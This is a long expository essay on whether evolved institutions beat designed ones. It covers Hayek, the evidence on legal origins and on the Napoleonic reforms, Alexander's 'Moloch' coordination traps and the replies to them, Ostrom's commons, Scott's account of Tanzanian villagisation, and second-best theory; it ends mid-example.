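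Survival is also weak evidence that an institution is good if it has faced few alternatives. Hayek wrote in *The Fatal Conceit* that continuing competition is necessary even to preserve what people have already achieved. But some institutions last because they prevent competition. Craft guilds in many European towns had the legal power to keep non-members out of a trade, so nobody there could test whether the trade would do better without a guild. Neighbouring countries also copy one another's laws, so ten countries with the same rule may provide only one test of it.

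In a blog post, *You Think This Is Bad* (2016), the statistician Cosma Shalizi made the general objection that survival shows at best that institutions are good at "reproducing themselves from generation to generation", not that they have any human or ethical merit. The post was an April Fools' attempt to build a better case for conservatism, and Shalizi admitted that it included fallacies and exaggerations. He argued instead that present institutions are unjust, but people are too ignorant and selfish to improve them reliably. Reopening a settled question can also start a fight that the powerful will probably win. This argument for caution doesn't assume that old institutions contain any wisdom, so it is harder to refute by pointing to bad ones.

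Some readers have charged Hayek with recommending blind submission to the results of any unplanned process. Gray (1982), in *F. A. Hayek and the Rebirth of Classical Liberalism*, defended him by treating spontaneous order as a value-free idea that explains how institutions arise without approving of them. This answers the charge but weakens the argument from survival, because if the idea is value-free, anyone defending an old institution must give a separate reason for thinking it good.

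### Old rules in new conditions

A rule that once worked well may stop working when circumstances change. The economists Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn studied how people respond to this in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021). They expected tradition to be more useful where children grew up in conditions like those their parents had known. They used reconstructed temperatures since the year 500 to measure how much the climate had varied from one generation to the next where each population's ancestors lived. People whose ancestors had experienced more of this variation put less weight on tradition in modern surveys, and their customs had changed more.

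The study measured attachment to tradition and did not test whether particular traditions were good. But it is consistent with a more limited version of the argument from survival, in which lessons from the past are valuable when the present resembles it. That condition holds for manioc, whose roots are still poisonous. It is less likely to hold for rules about work or family life in a country that industrialized within two generations.

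The economist Robin Hanson thinks the whole process has broken down. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argued that the world once had many small cultures, and that war, famine and disease regularly destroyed some of them. Today a few large cultures dominate. They copy one another, rarely die, and change their values faster than before. Hanson argued that harmful changes can now accumulate because hardly anything removes them. He calls this cultural drift, and his main example is the fall in birth rates below the level that keeps a population from shrinking.

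Hanson's argument supports old customs over new ones, since selection was stronger when the old ones spread. But it has the same weakness as the argument from survival, because "adaptive" only means good at persisting. People in a country with few children may be living as they want to. Hanson can reply that when a culture dies out, its values disappear too, including the ones its members cherish. That gives its members a reason to care about persistence, though they may care about other things too.

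By contrast, nobody has had time to test new institutions. In *Radical Markets And The Question Of Rational Design*, Prewitt (2018) argued that Facebook became an important institution before users or governments could form a considered opinion of it, and that by the time they could, it had changed again. Twitter likewise replaced old norms of public discussion within a few years. Prewitt took no position on whether the new norms were worse, but he saw no reason to credit them with the wisdom of long experience. He concluded that if people don't deliberately redesign their institutions, technology will reshape them chaotically.

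### Judging one rule by the others

Hayek did allow people to criticize inherited rules. He called his method immanent criticism, which means testing a rule against others in the same system. He wrote that the test of any rule is always "some other rule which for the purpose in hand we regard as unquestioned". English common law, for example, once let an unmarried woman own property but transferred control of much of it to her husband when she married. A critic using Hayek's method could ask how this fitted with the law's other assumptions about adults and their property. Hayek's final test was whether the rules allow different people's actions to fit together, so he would tolerate some logical inconsistency among rules that did.

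Timothy Sandefur argued in a 2009 Cato Unbound essay that consistency is no substitute for justice. Judges in the American slave states sometimes resolved contradictions in the law by declaring enslaved people a unique category with its own rules, or by treating them more consistently as property. Both approaches removed an inconsistency but left the injustice in place. Sandefur also discussed *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down a state law against gay sex. Conservatives used Hayek's arguments to defend the old moral tradition, but supporters of the ruling could also use them to argue that the court had made the law more consistent with American principles of liberty.

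Prewitt objected to the aim of Hayek's method, which was to maintain or restore an existing order. He wrote that good societies often fall short of their own aspirations and know it, so their rules can serve values they do not yet meet. He took his alternative from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In Dworkin's theory, a judge looks for an interpretation that fits the history of the law, which rules out a sudden break. The interpretation must also show that history in its best moral light.

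In Prewitt's example, the early United States gave the vote mainly to white men who owned property. The principle that only such men deserve a vote could explain this practice, but it is indefensible. Another principle, that members of a community matter equally and should take part in decisions about how it is governed, explains why those men voted at all and is worth keeping. Applied properly, it extends the vote to everyone else, so the reformer uses what was valuable in the institution to get rid of the rest.

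Dworkin's method gives a reformer much more freedom than Hayek's, but it relies on a moral judgement that the old rules don't supply. The exclusive principle fits the early voting rules at least as well as the equal principle does, so someone who prefers the equal one must already think that equality is better. Hayek's method has a similar gap, because it doesn't explain which rules a critic should leave unquestioned, and a defender of slavery and an abolitionist would choose different ones.

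### The common law and economic growth

Economists have tried to test the argument from survival. If evolved institutions are better, countries that have them should do better, other things being equal. Mahoney (2001), in *The Common Law and Economic Growth: Hayek Might Be Right*, compared countries that use common law with those that use civil law, the tradition based on comprehensive codes. The common-law countries had grown faster between 1960 and 1992. Mahoney also found an advantage for the common law when using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the law from other influences.

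Ten years later Mahoney helped to undermine this result. In *Legal Origin or Colonial History?*, Klerman, Mahoney and colleagues (2011) pointed out that most countries got their legal system from the European power that colonized them. These powers also brought different policies on schools, health and local government. In 1960, life expectancy averaged about 54 years in former British colonies and 46 in former French ones, and a larger share of children went to primary school in the former British colonies.

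From 1960 to 2007, income per person grew by an average of 2.01% a year in common-law countries and 1.53% in countries with French civil law. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Income per person grew by 2.30% a year in former British colonies and 0.95% in former French colonies, and that gap was very unlikely to be due to chance. Over forty-seven years, growth at 2.30% nearly triples income per person, while growth at 0.95% raises it by a little more than half.

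To separate the effects of law from those of empire, Klerman and colleagues looked at countries where the two did not match. Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal, like France, gave their colonies versions of French civil law. If civil law slowed growth, these colonies should have grown as slowly as the French ones, but their growth was statistically indistinguishable from that of former British colonies. They also examined places such as South Africa and Sri Lanka, where Britain took over from another colonizer and kept part of the earlier civil law. These grew slightly faster than former British colonies with pure common law. Education and life expectancy in 1960 accounted for the remaining differences in growth, while the use of juries, precedent and independent judges seemed to make no difference.

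These comparisons have their own problems, because Britain may have taken over places that already had better prospects, and colonies that kept their old law may have done so because it was working well. Still, the evidence that common law helps economies grow looks much weaker than it did in 2001.

It was also an odd test of evolved institutions. The common law grew up gradually in England, but colonial governments imposed it on India and Nigeria, just as the French imposed their codes. Mahoney had emphasized a different contrast between the two traditions, in a passage that La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2008) quote in *Economic Consequences of Legal Origins*. The French revolutionaries and Napoleon wanted to use state power to change property rights and to stop judges from interfering, so civil law became more compatible with an active central government. A difference in growth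 might therefore reflect how much governments did rather than whether anyone had designed the law.

### Reforms that arrived with an army

Between 1792 and 1815, French armies occupied parts of Germany and replaced institutions that had lasted for centuries. They abolished the guilds and what remained of feudalism, and introduced a civil code that made people equal before the law. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, used this as a natural experiment, because the French had chosen where to invade for military and ideological reasons rather than economic ones. If designed institutions imposed from outside do harm, the occupied areas should have fallen behind.

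The study covered nineteen German territories, eight of which the French had controlled for three to nineteen years. Income figures don't exist for most of the period, so the researchers instead used the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000. They concentrated on the thirteen territories west of the river Elbe, because feudalism had been stronger to the east. In 1800, about 12% of people in the occupied western territories lived in such towns, compared with 8% in the unoccupied ones. By 1900 the shares were 44% and 36%. After allowing for lasting differences between territories, the researchers estimated that nineteen years of French rule had raised the urban share in 1900 by about 12 percentage points.

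Acemoglu and colleagues also scored each territory by how long the main reforms had been in force, and territories with higher scores urbanized more. They thought the reforms had removed barriers to new businesses just before industrialization made their removal important. In Cologne and Aachen, for instance, guild restrictions had significantly delayed the adoption of spinning and weaving machines. An earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2009), said the evidence did not support the view that evolved institutions are inherently superior to designed ones.

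They were more cautious about the benefits. In the 2011 paper they wrote that the absence of harm was fairly clear, but the positive effects were statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis. They also noted that faster growth would not prove that people were better off overall, given the suffering the occupation caused.

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, then challenged the dates behind the reform scores, arguing that 31 of the 57 they checked were wrong. The original study had counted Westphalia's civil code as lasting five years, until the French left. But Prussia, which took over the territory, never restored the old economic and legal order, so Kopsidis and Bromley counted forty years of reform by 1850. They also removed the abolition of serfdom from the score, because serfdom had practically disappeared from places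 such as Westphalia before Napoleon arrived. The table gives the average number of years the reforms had been in force by 1850.

| | Occupied | Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | Unoccupied, east of the Elbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acemoglu and colleagues** | 32.4 | 16.3 | 25.1 |
| **Kopsidis and Bromley** | 32.8 | 28.5 | 32.0 |

With the new dates, most of the difference between occupied and unoccupied territories disappears. Kopsidis and Bromley added that only about 5% of Germans had lived under direct French occupation for more than six years. They thought coal production, which began in several regions shortly after 1840, explained industrialization better than French occupation did.

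Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, objected that thirteen or even nineteen territories are too few for the usual methods of measuring uncertainty. A method better suited to small samples gave far wider ranges. For nineteen years of French rule, the estimated effect on the urban share in 1900 ran from a fall of about 33 percentage points to a rise of about 41, so the reforms could have done great harm, great good or neither.

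Edwards therefore turned to more detailed records from late nineteenth-century Prussia, which covered hundreds of counties and included teachers' incomes, labourers' wages and tax payments. Most of the counties the French had controlled were in the west, where landlords were weaker and rural industry was widespread before the invasion. After allowing for these older regional differences, Edwards found no sign that French rule had helped, whether it lasted three years or nineteen. This removes the best evidence that the imposed institutions were an improvement. But Edwards found no sign of lasting economic damage either, and we would expect some if the guilds and feudal dues had held centuries of hidden economic wisdom.

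## Moloch: outcomes that nobody chose

A bad institution can last even when everyone under it knows that it is bad. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day. If anyone breaks a rule, speaks against one or fails to enforce one, all the other citizens must unite to kill that person. Nobody likes the shocks, but each citizen expects the others to enforce the rules, so they all carry on. If everyone stopped at once, no one would be left to do the killing, but anyone who stopped first would expect to be killed.

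The essay takes its title from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* (1956), in which Ginsberg blames an ancient god, Moloch, for prisons, smokestacks and armies. Alexander thought that picturing the system as a being with a will makes it easier to notice that it has none.

Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Typically, people competing for something such as profit, votes or territory get a chance to do better by giving up something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest lose ground or die out. Once everyone has taken it, they are in roughly the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they gave up. In an arms race, for example, each country buys missiles because its neighbours do, and they all end up poorer and about as safe as before.

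### A thousand fish farms

The essay's main worked example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), Alexander's repost of an older critique of libertarianism, which he warned no longer fully reflected his views. In it, a thousand companies each own a fish farm on the same lake, and each farm earns $1,000 a month when the water is clean. But each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month. If all thousand pollute, each loses $1,000 a month and earns nothing.

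A filter that removes one farm's waste costs its owner $300 a month and returns $1 to each of the 1,000 farms on the lake, including the owner's. The owner loses $299 a month, although the farms together gain $1,000 from the $300 spent.

If *k* farms have no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars a month, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without one earns | The whole lake earns |
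|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 | $700 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

In Alexander's story, every farm starts with a filter and earns $700. An owner called Steve disconnects his and earns $999, while the others drop to $699 and begin to copy him. Once four hundred farms have disconnected, Steve earns only $600, so he asks everyone to sign a pact to use filters. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999, and the others start disconnecting their filters again.

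An owner gains $299 a month by disconnecting the filter, whatever the others do. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom row of the table, where nobody has a filter and nobody earns anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players, and the owners can end up there even if they all understand the table and are no greedier than most people.

The problem arises because each owner receives so little of the benefit of filtering. A company that owned 301 of the farms would install filters on all of them, because each filter would return $301 to it. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because the waste drifts across the boundaries, and Alexander says he chose fish farming for that reason. His solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who doesn't filter. With these numbers, a reliable fine of $300 a month would be enough.

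### Races and stalemates

Alexander gives fourteen examples in two groups. In the first ten, intense competition makes people give up whatever they could trade for an advantage. He imagines rats on a crowded island. Some give up making art to spend more time looking for food. These rats leave more descendants, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

In the other four, something like social stigma limits the competition, so conditions don't keep getting worse, but nobody can improve them either. Scientists might all prefer stricter statistical methods, for instance, but a researcher who adopts them alone will have fewer striking results to publish. Alexander also mentions the US Congress. Only 9% of Americans liked it at the time, but among those who knew who their own representative was, 62% approved of that person. Representatives keep their seats by pleasing their own districts,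 even at the expense of the rest of the country.

Alexander uses one name for both examples, but they also differ in whether the better outcome would last without enforcement, and this difference matters more to a designer. In the country with the electric shocks, people would have to coordinate only one change, because nobody would gain by going back. On the lake, all thousand owners could install filters tomorrow and each would still gain $299 by disconnecting, so the agreement would need enforcement for as long as there are fish farms. If Mackie was right, the associations against foot-binding were solving the first kind of problem, and nobody had to police the change once enough families had switched.

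His comparison of institutions to rivers is broader still. From the top of a tall building in Las Vegas, he wondered why anyone had built a giant indoor replica of ancient Rome in a desert, since he could think of no philosophy that would justify it. He concluded that uneven gambling laws and the way human brains respond to gambling had made such a place profitable before anyone thought of building it. But incentives can produce something without trapping anyone. Many visitors enjoy Las Vegas, and its owners and employees would be unlikely to vote to close it.

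If Alexander is right about the real traps, thinking of something better is easy, and a designer's main task is to get everyone to switch together and keep them from switching back. But he admitted that many utopias skip the hard problems, or "would fall apart in ten minutes if actually implemented." So his claim covers only changes whose effects people already understand. Unlike the fish-farm owners, real reformers almost never have a table that gives the result of every choice.

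His small utopias would also have less unanimous support than he suggested. Companies that receive government subsidies want to keep them, and so do many of their employees. Firms that sell medical-record software can profit when hospitals struggle to switch to a competitor, and in 2016 the US Congress passed a law against deliberately obstructing the exchange of records. These look more like Knight's conflicts over who gets what than like outcomes that nobody wants. A reformer who mistakes a conflict for a trap will keep explaining the benefits of change to people who oppose it because they know what they would lose.

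### Why things are not worse

Alexander lists four restraints on competition to explain why so much of what people value survives. The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they don't have to fight over it. He thought people today were living through a similar period of plenty, in which they could pursue art and philosophy without losing out to rivals who had given them up.

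Physical limits are the second restraint. A slave owner who cuts costs by withholding food and sleep soon gets less work done, so even a completely ruthless owner will stop somewhere. But where he stops depends on what a body can endure, and the conditions can still be appalling.

The third restraint is that many competitions reward people for giving others what they want. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. Alexander thought this explained much of the success of capitalist democracies, but he considered the restraint fragile. The growers might find a pesticide that raises yields and makes customers ill without their knowing why. A baby boom might leave five people competing for each job, so that the plantation could cut wages, or a machine might replace the pickers. The plantation also has no reason to protect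 a rare bird that neither its customers nor its workers care about.

The last restraint is coordination, which Alexander reduces to agreements plus a way of enforcing them. Governments supply both, but so do students who shun classmates for cheating. He expected new technology to weaken the other three restraints and doubted that coordination would improve fast enough to compensate.

### Three ways to get stuck

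The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made finer distinctions in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about why societies leave obvious improvements undone. His main example is babies whom doctors must feed through a vein because their digestive systems do not work. For decades the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil, and many of these babies developed liver damage. In one study, 42 babies with liver damage received fish oil instead; three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 who stayed on soybean oil, twelve died and six needed transplants. The soybean group came from an earlier period, so better general care may explain part of the difference. Still, when Yudkowsky was writing, American doctors needed special permission to use the fish oil.

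Yudkowsky sorts such failures into three kinds:

- **The people who decide are not the people who benefit.** A large study would have settled the question about fish oil, but scientists get most of their credit for discoveries and little for confirming someone else's.
- **The people who decide can't get information they can trust.** Suppose a reliable used car is worth $10,000, but buyers can't tell it from a bad one and offer $8,000. Some honest sellers withdraw, which makes the remaining cars worse on average and buyers warier still. Someone who raises the alarm about a baby formula has a similar problem, because many other people are raising alarms and some of them are wrong.
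- **A better equilibrium exists, but nobody can move to it alone.** The village that kept its worse trading convention was stuck in this way, and so are people who would all prefer a new website for classified advertisements.

Each kind of fault needs a different repair. A health service could reward officials for how patients fare, or pay independent experts to check an alarming claim, while users of a website need a way to switch to another one together. Yudkowsky thought the worst systems had several of these faults at once, so that if one were repaired, the others would still keep the system from changing.

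The third kind becomes even harder to escape when it depends on what people think other people believe. *Moloch's Toolbox (2/2)*, another chapter of the book, gives a hypothetical example in which investors associate red hair with business success. A new company usually has to raise money several times before it makes a profit. An early investor who thinks hair colour is irrelevant will still avoid a blond founder if later investors seem likely to refuse. Those later investors may have the same concern about the investors who come after them. So every investor could privately think the stereotype is silly and still act on it. Some venture capitalists told Yudkowsky that their industry worked this way, while others had different explanations for its faults.

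He found the same pattern in elections where the candidate with the most votes wins. A voter who likes Carol best, then Bob, then Alice will vote for Bob if Carol seems to have no chance, and Carol has no chance partly because her other supporters reason the same way. But expectations can change quickly, so a trap of this sort may look permanent until shortly before it ends. Yudkowsky suggested that American support for same-sex marriage grew slowly for years while politicians avoided the subject because journalists treated any endorsement as a blunder. In his account, a few politicians then endorsed it without harm, and others soon followed.

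His three categories are broad enough to cover almost any failure. He admits that he fitted ordinary irrationality into the second by "a clever sleight-of-hand", so fitting a problem into one of them doesn't show that the explanation is correct. The baby formula problem also proved less intractable than the book implied, since the US Food and Drug Administration approved the fish-oil product in 2018, the year after the book came out.

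### Repeated play and mixed motives

José Luis Ricón, who blogs as Artir and wrote *The Non-Non-Libertarian FAQ* in reply to Alexander, argued in 2015 that people get out of traps all the time. He pointed out that most real dilemmas are not played once between strangers. In the two-player game described earlier, suppose that after every round there is an even chance of another, and that each player will stop cooperating for good if the other defects. Cooperating then brings an expected total of 6, from an average of two rounds at 3 each. Defecting brings 5 in the first round and an expected 1 afterwards, which is also 6. If the chance of another round is any higher, cooperating brings the higher expected total.

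In principle, the same threat would work on the lake. If everyone would disconnect as soon as one owner did, that owner would lose $700 a month in exchange for a single payment of $999. But suppose each filter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in any month. With a thousand filters, the chance that at least one breaks is 63%, so the arrangement would probably collapse in its first month. The owners could agree to overlook an occasional breakdown, but then some would disconnect their filters and claim they had broken. Repetition helps most in small groups whose members can see what the others are doing and why.

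Artir's solution for the lake was a contract that takes effect only if all thousand owners sign it, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. This is better than Steve's pact because no owner can gain by staying out while the rest go ahead. Each owner earns $700 a month if everyone signs and nothing if anyone refuses.

It also gives every owner a veto. As Artir recognized, a stubborn owner could demand a payment from each of the other 999 before signing, and if several try this, the deal may never happen. If the contract instead took effect with 990 signatures, those who signed would earn $690 and the ten who didn't would earn $990, so owners would compete to be among the ten. The contract also needs a court that can inspect filters and collect fines, so it assumes that a good deal of government already exists.

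Artir's other main objection was that Alexander assumed people were completely selfish, and that assuming 95% selfishness instead would change a great deal. Real people cooperate more than the theory predicts. In *Prisoners and Their Dilemma* (2013), the economists Menusch Khadjavi and Andreas Lange had inmates of a German women's prison play the game, and more than half cooperated. On the lake, though, a little kindness isn't enough. An owner who values a dollar earned by another farm at five cents will see about $51 of benefit in a $300 filter. To buy one willingly, the owner would have to value that dollar at about thirty cents. Mildly kind owners might do more good through easier actions, such as reporting a neighbour's broken filter or voting for an inspector.

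Artir also thought the country with the electric shocks would not last. Someone would tell their family over dinner that the rules were absurd. The family would agree and confide in friends, and word would spread until everyone knew that everyone else agreed. This might happen in a country where people can trust their relatives, but in East Germany some secret police informers reported on their own spouses.

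### How bad is competition?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019), the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the essay is gloomy because it treats the world as if competition were perfect. Under perfect competition, so many rivals sell the same thing that anyone who sacrifices even a little profit goes out of business. Most people and companies have more slack than that. Mowshowitz pointed out that poison isn't regularly found in coffee, that employers often pay more than the minimum wage, and that the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little on their armies. Artir had similarly cited studies that found no competition among countries to allow more air pollution, though he acknowledged some evidence that countries compete to weaken laws that protect workers from dismissal.

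Alexander could reply that he had listed the restraints himself and was worried about what would happen as they weakened. But Mowshowitz's examples count against the idea that competitors will sacrifice any value once one of them finds a way to gain from it. His criticism applies better to the rats than to the fish farms. After Steve disconnects, the other owners still make $699 a month, and nobody is driving them out of business. They disconnect because it pays, and it would pay just as well if they sold their fish in different countries and never competed for customers.

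Hanson, who fears that modern cultures face too little selection, took Moloch to be mainly a name for competition, which he credited with everything that has gone right with life and humanity. He argued that over four billion years competition has, on average, produced lives worth living, including those of about a hundred billion humans. Where people are stuck in a bad equilibrium, he would rather they try out solutions on a small scale than put one ruler in charge of everything.

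Some of Hanson's readers objected that Moloch means bad equilibria, with or without competition, and the fish farms support their reading. His historical claim is also hard to check, since nobody knows whether the average animal's life has been worth living. But his point about credit is fair. The pressure that makes a plantation owner look for cheaper labour also makes competitors look for better coffee, and a designer who removed all of it would lose both effects. Rules can instead change which moves a competition rewards without ending it. A fine for polluting, for example, would still let the fish farms compete on the quality of their trout.

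### A god of missing technology

*Meditations on Mot* (2023), a dialogue by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, makes fun of the idea of blaming Moloch. Carl blames the world's suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of death, who stands for the technology people don't have. He says Mot is why children die of diseases nobody has cured and why there are no cities in space. His friend Allen objects that nothing is holding technology back, because lacking it is the normal condition and progress is hard work. Carl agrees, and asks why the same isn't true of coordination.

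Carl concludes that "we could just agree" is an appeal to magic. People had to invent ways of cooperating. He thinks the limited liability company, which lets strangers invest together without risking everything they own, did as much for prosperity as the steam engine. Even when everyone likes the general idea of a reform, someone has to settle competing interests, write an agreement people can trust and stop anyone from hijacking it.

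This is a good criticism of the essay as a guide to action, because the idea of "Moloch" doesn't help the fish farmers decide whether they need a contract, an inspector or a king. But the comparison with Mot leaves out a difference. Nobody knows how to cure an incurable disease, whereas the fish farmers know what to do and have the equipment, but each has a reason not to use it. Alexander's idea explains why people fail to adopt improvements they already understand, which is a smaller but more useful claim than blaming one villain for nearly all human misery.

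### Commons that their users govern

Both Alexander's king and Artir's court stand outside the group they control. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who had managed without either. These people shared common-pool resources, such as fishing grounds, forests and irrigation systems, which many people use and any of them can deplete. According to *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010), many scholars before the 1980s assumed that users could not organize themselves to look after such resources. These scholars often recommended that governments impose state control or private ownership.

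Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes an inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred local fishers were fighting over the best spots in the early 1970s. After more than a decade of trial and error, they settled on a rota. Every September they listed the fishing sites, spaced far enough apart that the nets would not interfere, and drew lots for them. Each day until January every boat moved one site east, and after that one site west, so everyone got a turn at the good sites. The rota needed hardly any policing. A fisher due at a good site would be there at dawn and would soon notice an intruder, and the others would back him up because they expected their own turns.

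The fishers deliberately chose these rules themselves, for a stated purpose, while they were inside the trap. This counts against the claim that only someone with a god's-eye view can change everyone's behaviour. They also didn't have to become less selfish, because under the rota the person next to a cheat had the most to gain from catching him.

Ostrom drew on cases like this, and on failures, to identify eight principles that seemed to characterize lasting arrangements. The principles include clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that suit local conditions, and a way for users to take part in changing those rules. Monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders.

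Cox and his co-authors scored 91 later studies on how well they supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork. The reviewers also coded 77 individual cases. A case supported a principle if the community had the principle in place and managed its resource well, or lacked it and failed. Every principle had at least twice as many supporting cases as opposing ones.

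These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that the principles cause success. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easier to agree on rules and to avoid overfishing. Many case reports didn't mention every principle, so the reviewers had to leave those entries blank. Cox and colleagues worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom was based, and drew partly on a library there that specialized in research on commons. They tried to limit bias by following each study's conclusions over their own impressions and by taking the lower score when two coders disagreed.

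The evidence is also hard to extend from a fishing harbour to a whole society. A hundred fishers in Alanya could recognize each other's boats. Alexander's example of a real trap is the cod fishery off Newfoundland, where fleets from several countries fished a huge stretch of ocean until the stock collapsed. He blamed resistance to regulation and wrote that the government could have saved the cod with strict quotas. But Canada took control of most of those waters in 1977 and set catch limits every year, and it still had to close the fishery in 1992. Ministers were slow to cut the limits when the warnings came, but the government's own scientists had also greatly overestimated the stock for much of the 1980s.

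## What a designer would have to know

Canada's fisheries scientists badly overestimated the stock of one fish species in waters they surveyed every year. Someone designing a whole society from first principles would need to know far more than they did, and critics of design doubt that anyone could know enough. But these critics point to different kinds of ignorance, and fixing one may not fix the others.

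### Scattered and unspoken knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that no planner ever has all the relevant facts about people's wants and the available resources. He granted that with those facts, finding the best use for the resources would be a matter of logic. A panel of experts might have most of the scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers have empty space this week. Such facts soon go out of date, and often only the person who knows them is in a position to use them.

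Hayek didn't think a planning office could get this knowledge from statistics, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in quality or location. A table of coal stocks might include a heap that nobody can reach because the road has flooded. He concluded that planners would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot". That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Canneries then use less of it and look for substitutes, without having to know why the price rose.

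The Polish economist Oskar Lange, one of the socialists Hayek was answering, had proposed that a planning board could find the right prices by raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, he added that a computer could now solve the equations in under a second. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hayek points out that a faster computer doesn't help a planner who has no data to put into it.

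In *Rationalism in Politics* (1947), the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott divided knowledge into technical knowledge, which can be written down as rules, and practical knowledge, which exists only in use. People can't put practical knowledge into words, so they learn it by working alongside someone who has it. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, which helps someone who can already cook but is of little use to a person who has never seen a kitchen. Oakeshott thought reformers who start from first principles mistake technical knowledge for all knowledge. He included Hayek in this criticism, because he thought a plan to resist all planning belonged to the same style of politics.

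A government could learn some scattered facts by asking for them, but it can't learn a skill this way if the person who has it can't describe it. The government can still benefit from the skill by leaving that person free to use it. So both arguments count heavily against a plan that assigns everyone their tasks, but much less against choosing general rules. In *Hayek*, the political theorist Nick Cowen compares designing general rules to growing a lawn, much as Hayek compared it to growing a crystal.

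### Villages in straight lines

Governments often make this problem worse by simplifying the societies they govern. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James C. Scott argued that officials can't tax, conscript or vaccinate people they can't find, so they have imposed permanent surnames, standard measures, land registers and straight streets to make society easier to monitor from a distance. Officials may then treat this simplified picture as the whole. Scott illustrates the danger with German forestry, where foresters replaced mixed woodland with even rows of spruce or pine because these were easy to count and cut. The first generation of trees did very well. But foresters had also removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety that kept the soil healthy, and in some places the second generation yielded 20% to 30% less timber.

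Scott's best-known human case is Tanzania. Its first president, Julius Nyerere, wanted rural people to live together in villages and farm partly in common, a policy he called *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood". Most lived in scattered homesteads, where the government found it hard to provide schools, clinics and clean water. Nyerere at first insisted that nobody should have to move. By 1973 about two million people lived in the new villages, a small minority of the rural population.

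Late that year he made the move compulsory. Mapolu's *Tanzania* describes a programme to quickly replace small, isolated groups of households with large villages across the entire mainland countryside. Officials often chose sites beside roads and laid out the houses in rows. Soldiers and militia helped move families, and in many places they destroyed the old houses so nobody could return. According to African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020), whole villages burned, and many of the new ones lacked adequate planning or sanitation. Scott put the number of people moved by force at five million or more, while The Citizen's *Nyerere’s ‘ujamaa’ villages as economic development clusters* gives eight million people in 8,200 villages. The totals are hard to compare, partly because officials also registered some existing settlements as new villages.

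The planners had overlooked how people farmed. A household might work several plots with different soils, mix its crops, and let exhausted land recover. Though it looked untidy, this meant that a single dry spell or pest rarely destroyed everything. After the move, some families had to walk for hours to reach their fields and could no longer guard them against animals. Others got land they didn't know. A farmer who knew which hollow stayed damp in a dry year could not use that knowledge once the hollow was a day's journey away. Too many people and cattle were soon using the same ground around the villages.

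Tanzania exported 540,000 tons of maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974, according to figures from the scholar Mahmood Mamdani cited in African Arguments. The forced moves can't explain the whole change, because they had only just begun and the country was also suffering from drought and high oil prices. But farming did not recover as the government intended. Its plan for 1976–81 called for cotton output to grow by 14.4% a year, but output shrank slightly. The villages did bring schools and clinics within reach of many more people, which was one of the policy's aims.

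Scott didn't think simplification alone was enough to cause a disaster. He thought the worst cases also needed rulers with great confidence in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. Missing knowledge therefore only partly explains what happened in Tanzania, since the farmers had the knowledge and would have acted on it if they could. While moving to the villages was voluntary, the government could have learned something from how few people chose to go. It lost that information too when it began forcing people to move.

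Cato Unbound notes that Scott has been surprisingly influential among market liberals, given that he called himself a "crude Marxist". Market liberals have good reason to like his chapter on Tanzania, but Scott also wrote that large companies simplify the world much as states do, because they too need things they can count and compare.

### When one fault offsets another

A planner who knew every local fact would still have to know how institutions affect one another. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

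Suppose people will buy *Q* units of a product if the price is 100 − *Q*. The product costs nothing to make, but each unit does 40 of damage to people living near the factory. The first unit is worth almost 100 to its buyer and the sixtieth is worth 40. Every unit after that does more damage than it is worth, so the best output is 60.

A company with a monopoly earns *Q* × (100 − *Q*), which is highest when it makes 50 units. Society misses out on ten more units that would each have been worth, on average, 5 more than the damage they do, a loss of 50. Suppose a reformer who believes in competition breaks up the company. Rival producers cut the price to zero, and people take 100 units. The last forty each do, on average, 20 more in damage than they are worth, a loss of 800.

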